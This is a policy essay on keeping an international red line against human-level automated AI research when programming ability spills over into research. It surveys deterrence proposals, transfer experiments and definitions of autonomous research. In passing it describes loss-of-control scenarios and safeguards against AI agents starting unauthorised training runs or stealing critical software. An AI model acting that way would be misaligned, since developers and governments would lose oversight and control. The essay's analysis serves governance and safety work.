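# Keeping a red line on human-level AI research when ability spills over from programming and other fields

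## What a red line on AI research is and why spillover threatens it

In international politics, a red line is a limit that a state announces in advance, warning that it will respond strongly to anyone who crosses it. Since 2024, scientists and strategists have proposed such lines for artificial intelligence. One would bar states from building or using AI systems that can do AI research as well as human researchers. Its proponents fear that these systems would design better successors, which would design better ones in turn, until neither rival governments nor the developer could keep up.

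Spillover, where training aimed at one ability improves another, makes a red line on AI research hard to keep even when everyone acts in good faith. Developers train models to write software because customers pay for it, and a large part of AI research is writing software. A company that wants only a better programmer may therefore end up with a better AI researcher as well. If spillover is strong, a state that forbids human-level AI research may have to forbid much else too, or see its rivals cross the line unintentionally while building something harmless.

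### What AI research consists of

AI research covers all the work of making better AI systems, including engineering. Companies usually call it AI research and development, or AI R&D. Some staff gather and clean the data a model learns from. Others write the code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips, and find out why runs stall. Researchers propose a change to the training method, try it on a small model, read the results and decide whether it is worth the cost of trying on a large one. After the main run, staff train the model further for particular kinds of work, test what it can do and build scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and memory for long tasks. All of this depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

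Human-level AI research is the ability of an AI system to do all the work of a leading developer's research staff about as well as they do. A system that writes nearly all the code but needs a person to tell it what to try does not meet that standard. AI systems were roughly at that stage in October 2026, when *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field for RAND, an American policy institute. Several leading developers reported that AI generated most of their new code, but no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

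A developer starts an intelligence recursion, also called recursive self-improvement, when it lets AI systems build their successors without human involvement. A developer could own a human-level system and never start a recursion. There are also many stages short of full autonomy. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale by researchers in China, which runs from development that people mostly lead to systems that improve their own way of improving.

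### Why a rival's automated research would alarm a state

The first concern about AI doing AI research is speed. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes a loop in which a developer gives its AI a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still. If the first model takes twelve months and each new model cuts the time to the next by a third, the fifth takes less than two and a half months, which leaves less time to check whether it is safe.

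METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied an early stage of this when it spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in control. That is roughly a doubling, which is far from a runaway loop. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that share properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several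 plausible readings.

A state would most fear the military use of a rival's faster AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. In their account, the lasting ability to field new weapons first matters more than any single weapon. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one state could pull so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would break that pattern, because a state could expand its research effort enormously once machines did the research. Nobody has tested either claim, but a defence ministry would not need proof to be afraid, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure it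 much.

Loss of control is a separate fear, and one that allies of the leading state would share. In a recursion AI systems would have wide licence to design their successors while human oversight was minimal, so the result might answer to no government at all. Chinese institutions have voiced a similar concern. TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has warned that self-improving AI may develop beyond human anticipation and control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.)

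Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves was "nonsense". He pointed out that such a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. These requirements are a good reason to expect recursive self-improvement to be slower than the simple arithmetic suggests, but they do less to justify a government ignoring it, given that OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an AI researcher.

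### The Beijing statement

Scientists made an early proposal for a red line at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

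IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines. Four concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, seriously damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these dangers. The remaining line, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", rules out any system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that builds its own successor.

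The word "able" is ambiguous in a way that matters for spillover. Suppose a laboratory has a model that could design a successor unaided, but its rules require people to approve and take part in every step. On a strict reading, the laboratory has crossed the line because the model has the ability, but on a looser reading it has complied because the model never acts alone. Spillover can push a developer over the strict version of the line without anyone deciding to cross it. The looser version is less vulnerable to this, since crossing it would require someone to remove the people from the process.

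Under the IDAIS statement's enforcement proposals, governments would register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or ability, and allow only countries whose rules meet a common standard into global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Senior Chinese officials heard the proposals on the second day. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic, but this did not commit them to anything.

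The idea has since spread beyond the scientists, although their dialogues have partly shifted to other risks. Their 2026 London meeting concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control as a further challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from a group of civil society organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, and to replace the companies' own limits with a common threshold that independent bodies verify. It also welcomed a call by more than 27 heads of state and government for AI to remain under human control. The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on AI.

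### Superintelligence Strategy and MAIM

A second proposal relies on threats and, in its simplest form, needs no treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no great power would let a rival approach it unopposed, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They want to turn these threats into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

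The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine of deterring an attack by threatening retaliation, but under MAIM a state disables a threatening project before it succeeds. The available measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start a forbidden project and more reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because the necessary data centres cost billions of dollars, give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury.

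All this requires some agreement about which projects are threatening. The strategy refers to "destabilizing AI projects" but doesn't define them exactly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, quotes a later post in which Hendrycks gave an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Hendrycks expected a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. An appendix to the strategy also lists fully autonomous AI research as a critical capability, alongside expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks. So the red line might forbid running such a fleet, or it might forbid the ability that makes the fleet possible.

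### What the line has to do for deterrence to work

Abecassis tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn in part from the work of the political scientist Michael Mazarr. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are credibly able to carry out their threat.
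5. They are credibly willing to.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

The first three concern the line itself. All three hold in Abecassis's own example, American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The implicit line is the start of a large-scale attack. China cannot invade without starting one, an invasion fleet is hard to hide, and both governments know what counts as an invasion.

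AI research fits the pattern less well. The pattern requires that nobody can get the forbidden result by another route, but Hendrycks and Khoja call recursion the most plausible path to dominance, which leaves room for others. At Anthropic the pace of progress roughly doubled with people still in charge, so a developer can gain a lot of speed before real recursion begins. Abecassis expects the speed-up to keep growing smoothly. A smooth increase would encourage salami slicing, in which a state approaches the forbidden result in steps too small for any one to justify a response.

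Monitoring is harder still. Even inside the United States, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research AI does, and METR saw Anthropic's data only because Anthropic invited it in. A foreign government has to rely on espionage. It may also have little time to act, because a recursion is a late point at which to intervene. Abecassis worries that the breakout time, the interval between permitted work such as autonomous software development and a decisive weapon, could be very short. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence.

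*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to improve monitoring by using the threat of sabotage to secure inspections. Abecassis considers this circular because the threat needs a red line that others can monitor, and monitoring needs the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to start with spying. If spies can see enough to start it, Abecassis's objection seems too strong; otherwise, it holds.

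Clear communication requires both sides to mean the same thing by the line. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and a rival's generals would have to answer the same question. Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that the line must be very precise. But even a deliberately vague line has to separate permitted conduct from prohibited conduct, and spillover makes this difficult.

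### The spillover objection

Abecassis argues that spillover would make it hard to draw a narrow red line against developing models able to staff a fleet of AI researchers. States might want such a line if waiting until the fleet is running would leave them too little time to react. The abilities of frontier models advance broadly, so a developer can make progress toward autonomous AI research without aiming at it. Building a model to lead the world at programming, for example, will probably also improve its ability in AI development. The line would then have to be about as broad as the progress it is meant to catch, and it would cover a lot of ordinary commercial work. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as MIRI's essay reads it, seems to promise that states can keep the benefits of safe AI progress and still avoid escalation. Strong spillover would make that promise very hard to keep.

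He says this is likely but does not measure it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. At Anthropic, AI began writing most of the code and research sped up at the same time, as the objection would predict. But Anthropic deliberately uses its models for AI research, so its case cannot show how much research ability would have emerged if no one had sought it. METR, however, concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Evidently, AI can become much better at programming without gaining all the abilities that AI research requires.

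A government that still wants the line therefore has to find out how strong the spillover is, and whether it extends to research taste or only to engineering. It also has to know what useful work the line would stop, since few people will support a ban that also blocks good programming tools. Finally, it has to decide whether a state can cross the line unintentionally, because the response to a crossing may be an attack on that state's data centres.

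## How better programming becomes AI research ability

How much programming skill helps an AI researcher depends on which parts of research are programming. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster from the same data in a different order. She writes code to reorder the data and adds it to an existing training program. The first run crashes, so she looks for the bug. Once the code works, she trains a small model on each order, keeping both runs going on rented chips for two days. The model trained on the new order does slightly better. She then has to decide whether the difference is real or due to chance, and whether to repeat the test on a larger model, try a third order or drop the idea.

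The table sorts this work by the skill it needs and by how anyone could tell whether it went well.

| Task | Main skill | How to tell good work from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging training code | Programming | Run the code and time it |
| Running experiments | Programming, plus steady supervision of long jobs | Check the logs for failed or mismatched runs |
| Reading results | Programming for the statistics, judgment for what they mean | Repeat the analysis or ask another expert |
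| Choosing experiments | Research taste | Wait weeks or months to see where the choice led |

The last column matters because models are easiest to train on work that a computer can grade. Tests can check code within seconds, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a researcher was right to drop an idea.

### Routes from one ability to the other

Writing code and running experiments for AI research takes the same skills as other programming, so no ability has to carry over from one field to another. Developers sell one general model to many kinds of customer, and the code that trains a language model is ordinary code, written in the same programming languages as a bank's payment system. A model that gets better at finding bugs in payment software also gets better at finding them in training code. A developer that wanted to avoid this would have to weaken the model on purpose.

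Reinforcement learning may spread ability further. In this kind of training, a model attempts each problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

credit for an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

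A correct answer earns the most credit on problems that the model usually fails. Programming and mathematics suit this training method because a computer can check the answers. If successful attempts share general habits, such as splitting a problem into cases or testing a guess before relying on it, the training may strengthen those habits in other work too, perhaps even in reading experimental results.

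Long tasks also require habits that have little to do with their subject. An agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) has to keep to its goal, notice when a step fails and check its work before stopping, whether it is repairing a large program or running a series of experiments. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a test of transfer in the other direction, from office work to programming. The researchers trained an open model on long office tasks that included no software engineering, and its scores rose on five outside tests, two of them in software engineering. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the score on one of these, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers saw similar habits of checking and repair in both kinds of work, though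 they caution that this does not prove a broad mechanism of transfer.

A model's ability can also grow after its developer has finished training it. MIRI points out that further training and scaffolding can extend a model in ways its developers do not entirely foresee. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same base model performed very differently on machine-learning engineering depending on the scaffold around it. A customer could therefore make a released programming model better at research engineering. The paper also notes that such gains depend on the particular scaffold, so they are less general than gains in the model itself.

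### What happens when developers train on one subject

Better programming clearly helps with the coding in AI research. It is less obvious whether reinforcement learning in one subject improves a model's performance in others, and several groups have tested this on small open models.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. (A "base" model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions.) Reinforcement learning raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by about 11 percentage points, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions lowered its score from 29.7% to 21.9%. The team also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. The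 training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems from the same project. They again used Qwen3-14B-Base, along with Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already learned to follow instructions. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on programming improves other abilities, which matters more for a red line. They trained two versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 programming problems and tested them on mathematics and logic puzzles.

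| Study | Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | GPQA | 42.4% | 47.3% |
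| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Mathematics | GPQA | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming | MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Programming | MATH500 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Two teams found that training on mathematics improved Qwen3's programming, which is decent evidence that spillover between subjects can happen, but the Gemma results show that it doesn't always happen. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics that Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran, Qwen's score rose on eight and Gemma's on four. After training on the same problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests.

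Some of the apparent transfer may only be a model learning to format its answers properly. On ACPBench, a test of planning, Huan and colleagues report that Qwen3 rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues report a rise from 54.3% to 66.1% for the same base model. The final scores are close, so most of the difference between the two gains comes from how well each team got the model to perform before training. Formatting can also hide ability. Li and colleagues attribute their base model's losses partly to the rigid layout of programming data, which led it to give answers the grading software could not read.

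The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 improved on four of five outside tests after training on programming, though some of the gains were tiny. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a more striking gain when they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's 48,000 mathematics problems and kept the number of training steps the same. The model scored 46.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. Programming practice apparently improved the model's mathematics more than the mathematics practice it replaced would have. The mixed training did not help on every test, and it left the model slightly worse at following instructions than training on mathematics alone.

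Some subjects also gain more than others from training in other fields. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models of two sizes on 3,000 examples from each of six fields, one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training in other fields. Scores in logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved much less unless the training included those tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar split in a smaller Qwen model. Training in any of four fields raised its mathematics scores, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly improved after training in other fields.

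Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that a field gains easily from training in other fields when it appeared often in the model's original training text. If so, AI research might gain easily too, since the web is full of machine-learning papers and code. But papers mostly record experiments that researchers chose to finish. They seldom include the ideas that researchers dropped and why, which a model would need to learn research taste.

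In the six-field experiments, the gains from training in other fields also shrank as the tests became harder. Scores rose clearly on easy programming and mathematics tests, considerably less on harder ones, and hardly at all on the hardest. Training on harder problems did not solve this. When the team restricted mathematics training mainly to difficult problems, the model scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on an easy programming test. A government should be careful about assuming that gains on exam questions will carry over to research that takes months.

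### Why the same training can help and harm

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose an explanation for these mixed results. In their account, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it picks each strategy. Let S be the strategies that the training most favours for a new problem, and M the strategies that would actually solve it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that after training

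chance of picking a strategy that works = P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the probability that the original model gave to those strategies.

The same programming practice can help a model with one research problem and hurt it on another. Suppose that after a disappointing experiment a model collects more data 50% of the time, adjusts the settings 30% of the time and questions the original idea 20% of the time. Programming practice then teaches it to use only the first two responses, in the same proportion as before. If the problem needs more data, the model's chance of responding correctly rises from 50% to 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), but if the idea is wrong, that chance falls from 20% to zero.

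The team compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the idea that training narrows the model's range. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts. Some of these may be rare strategies that the sample missed. Even so, "pure narrowing" is too simple a description of the training.

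This account suggests that programming practice should help most with AI research that, like programming, has a fixed goal, quick feedback and a fault to remove. Researchers also regularly have to conclude that a project is not worth doing, and programming exercises almost never reward a model for reaching that conclusion. However, none of these experiments tested research taste. They also used models with only 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results may not hold for the leading developers' larger systems.

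### Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

Another way to look for spillover is to compare many finished models. If models that program well also tend to do well in science, mathematics and planning, a single number, called a common factor, can summarise much of each model's performance. A strong common factor would suggest that a government cannot expect a model that leads the world in programming to be mediocre at everything else.

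*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, recommends a related method called "benchmark stitching", which combines scores from different models and tests to extrapolate progress. This is useful for following the field as a whole, but it provides little evidence about whether one ability causes another. A new flagship model usually has more computing power behind it and better training data in many subjects at once, so its scores would rise together even if programming practice did nothing for science.

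The distinction matters for a red line because a government can use a common factor to predict the results if developers carry on as they do now, but not if a developer, under a treaty, trained for programming and deliberately left research out. The training experiments come closer to testing that second case, and a single general ability explains their results poorly. If practising mathematics simply raised one underlying ability, Gemma's scores should not have fallen on ten of 14 outside tests while its mathematics scores mostly rose.

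### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies and nine were from universities. Seventeen of the 25 described a path on which AI first speeds up individual researchers by helping with programming, then takes over parts of a project while people keep the overall direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle autonomously. One company scientist said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" and might need only a little further work.

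Fifteen of the 25 participants nevertheless distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A forecaster in the group said that choosing experiments and implementing them belong to different clusters of skill. Two participants thought the difficulty was in validation, arguing that a machine can produce many ideas but someone still has to pick out the good ones. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

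These views are compatible, because someone can expect programming ability to lead to autonomous research and still expect a long delay at the stage of choosing what to do. Expectations about the length of the delay varied partly by employer. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff see unpublished results, but their employers also gain from optimism. Several academics said their own profession rewards scepticism.

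The study collected informed opinions, so it cannot measure spillover. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and one author did the main coding of the transcripts alone. Still, the first part of the forecast has held up well, since the leading developers now have AI write much of their new code.

### A test on unpublished research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the later stages. It used research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six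 days with $3,000 of model use, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled almost all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to patch one bug in the scaffold. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

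Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tabular data scored 1. The graders found the data and experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. A similar set-up with an older Claude model had earlier built and released an iPhone app on its own, so the problem was specific to research, not long projects in general.

The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and said they resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses produced weak results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had sought would work. An AI reviewer rejected the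 drafts in every round of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

So the split between ideas and execution needs some adjustment, because these agents could produce plausible ideas and carry out experiments but lacked the judgment to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good one. That judgment is close to what the two interviewees meant by validation, and it is the part of research that programming practice trains least.

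A stronger scaffold might have helped, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again ran tests too small to support a conclusion. More elicitation did make some difference, since earlier trials of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced papers too weak to send to the graders.

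The study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, but they plan further runs with newer models. The results therefore describe a gap in mid-2026 and cannot show how long it will last.

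The gap may also matter less to an AI developer than to a research conference. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score. AI agents are better at improving a score. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents could improve small language models through further training. They sometimes beat human engineers on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, but did not match the broad training that expert teams give a model.

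Research taste might also become easier to train. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS test found many of the same faults as the human graders. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as reinforcement learning rewards to help train models to choose experiments, much as they now use software tests as rewards. But both papers in the test deserved rejection, so it cannot distinguish a reviewer that recognises good research from one that rejects everything.

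### How far faster programming can speed up research

Suppose for now that spillover stops at engineering, and people still have to supply the taste. A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how much faster research could then go:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose a project needs eight days of programming and other engineering, and two days of thinking about what to do. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, the eight days shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 days. That is about 3.6 times faster, as the formula gives for p = 0.8 and s = 10. Even if the engineering took no time, the two days of thinking would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

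| Share sped up (p) | Speedup with s = 10 | Speedup with s = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |

This helps anyone who wants to draw a line. While people have to do a fifth of the work, further gains in programming soon make little difference, and a developer cannot reach a runaway recursion through better code alone. If AI took over another tenth of the work (p = 0.9, s = 10), the project would speed up more than if AI became infinitely fast at the eight-tenths it already does. Waiting also counts in the formula as work that AI does not speed up. If the same ten-day project consisted of five days of engineering, two of thinking and three of waiting for chips to finish a run, engineering ten times faster would speed it up only 1.8 times. Field's interviewees raised compute more often than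 any other constraint, in 11 of the 25 interviews.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these limits. A fivefold speedup could alarm a rival well before full automation. The formula also assumes that making engineering easier leaves the rest of the work unchanged, but a team that can run a hundred experiments with the effort ten used to take can choose them less carefully. Genewein and colleagues report that AI methods have become more efficient largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Where that holds, a developer with enough chips can partly make up for weaker judgment about which experiments to run by running more of them, and an AI that is only a very good engineer can do more of the research than the division of tasks suggests.

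The bottom rows of the table show where spillover would weaken a red line most. When engineering is a hundred times faster, extending that speed from 90% of the work to all of it raises the overall speedup from about nine times to a hundred. A developer that never set out to build an AI researcher could get most of the way there through ordinary improvements in programming, and would then need only a modest gain in judgment.

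## Choosing what the line forbids

Suppose a company trains a model to be the best programmer in the world and sells it to banks. Its engineers then find that the model can also do the work of the company's own research staff. Whether the company has crossed a red line depends on what the line forbids. States could forbid an ability, such as doing AI research at a human level. They could forbid certain conduct, such as running a fleet of AI researchers without human control. They could also cap how fast AI may speed up progress, or limit the chips, training and research that go into new models.

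| What the line forbids | Has the company crossed it? | What another state would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | Yes, as soon as the model can do the work | What the model can do at its best |
| A conduct | Only if the model does research without people in control | Who directs and approves the research |
| A speed | Only if progress passes the set rate | How fast the company is advancing, and why |
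| An input | Only if the training was too large or used a forbidden method | How many chips the company has and what they are doing |

### An ability

Forbidding the ability deals with the danger earliest. A model that can replace a research staff worries rivals even while it is used to write payment software, because its owner could switch it to AI research at any time. If the model is illegal, nobody has to guess when that will happen. Some developers already use ability thresholds in their safety policies.

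A line defined by what a system can do is the most vulnerable to spillover, because a company can cross it unintentionally and find out only afterwards. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do, but gave up on this because nobody can confidently predict that before training.

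A government could allow for surprises by placing the line somewhat below human level. But models' research abilities have developed unevenly, with engineering well ahead of judgment. If the line were at full human level, models would stay legal until their judgment caught up, and by then they would already have the other abilities that research requires. But a line low enough to give warning might forbid models that programmers already use.

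Another option is to forbid only models that a developer designs for AI research. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons takes this approach with lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. As Scher and colleagues point out, that wording does not try to stop anyone from making such a laser by accident. A similar rule for AI would let the programming company keep its model. It would also let a state obtain a model that can do AI research by ordering one designed for programming.

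### A conduct

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at running an intelligence recursion. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" once a rival state is running one with a huge fleet of AIs.

Under this rule, the programming company does not cross the line by owning its model, even if the model's ability spills over into AI research. The same is true under the looser reading of the Beijing statement. The rule also does not restrict the market for programming tools.

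Drawing the line at recursion leaves the short warning time that worried Abecassis. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. In that case, they argue, the monitoring that MAIM calls for would help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. But an earlier line would have to forbid something that comes before recursion, such as supervised but heavily automated research or the ability itself, and spillover makes both more likely.

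Developers are also openly planning to do what the line would forbid. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies intend to pursue a recursion. jacquesthibs (2026) says in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Any government that accepted the line would have to stop its own companies from doing what they have told investors and the public they hope to do.

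It is also hard to say when research becomes autonomous. The Beijing statement asks for "explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose an AI fleet proposes 400 experiments every night, and every morning an employee approves the whole list. A person has approved each experiment, but the AI systems are choosing the research. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". They held a two-day workshop for 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government policy, which agreed on four safeguards:

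1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does much of that work.
2. They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes out of AI-accelerated research.
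4. They should protect their critical software from theft by outsiders, by staff and by the AI systems themselves.

The first two would make approval meaningful, because the employee giving it would understand the plan for the next model and could see every training run. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not let AI systems assess safety evidence unless they have compelling grounds to trust those systems, so reading the fleet's own summary would not be enough. But these are all tasks for developers, and the disclosures go to the home government, so a rival would learn nothing from them unless that government shared them.

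The workshop also defined two thresholds as deadlines for the safeguards. One is reached when AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering, meaning that giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Spillover from programming alone could bring a laboratory past this threshold. If AI writes most of the code, losing it might well reduce productivity more than losing half the staff, even if people still choose every experiment.

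The other threshold is closer to what a rival fears. AI agents would cross it if they could gain catastrophic abilities, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people, within about a year. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. This definition combines an ability, a speed and an input, and Clymer and colleagues think AI may never meet it. They offer both thresholds as tools for communication and say explicitly that neither is a trigger for action. A state that wanted to threaten sabotage over either threshold would first have to work out how to tell from outside that a rival had crossed it.

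### A speed

Rivals fear automated research largely because it could be fast, so a line could limit the speed directly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists a cap on monthly capability gains as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement. Under such a cap, the programming company could keep its model as long as its later models did not improve too quickly.

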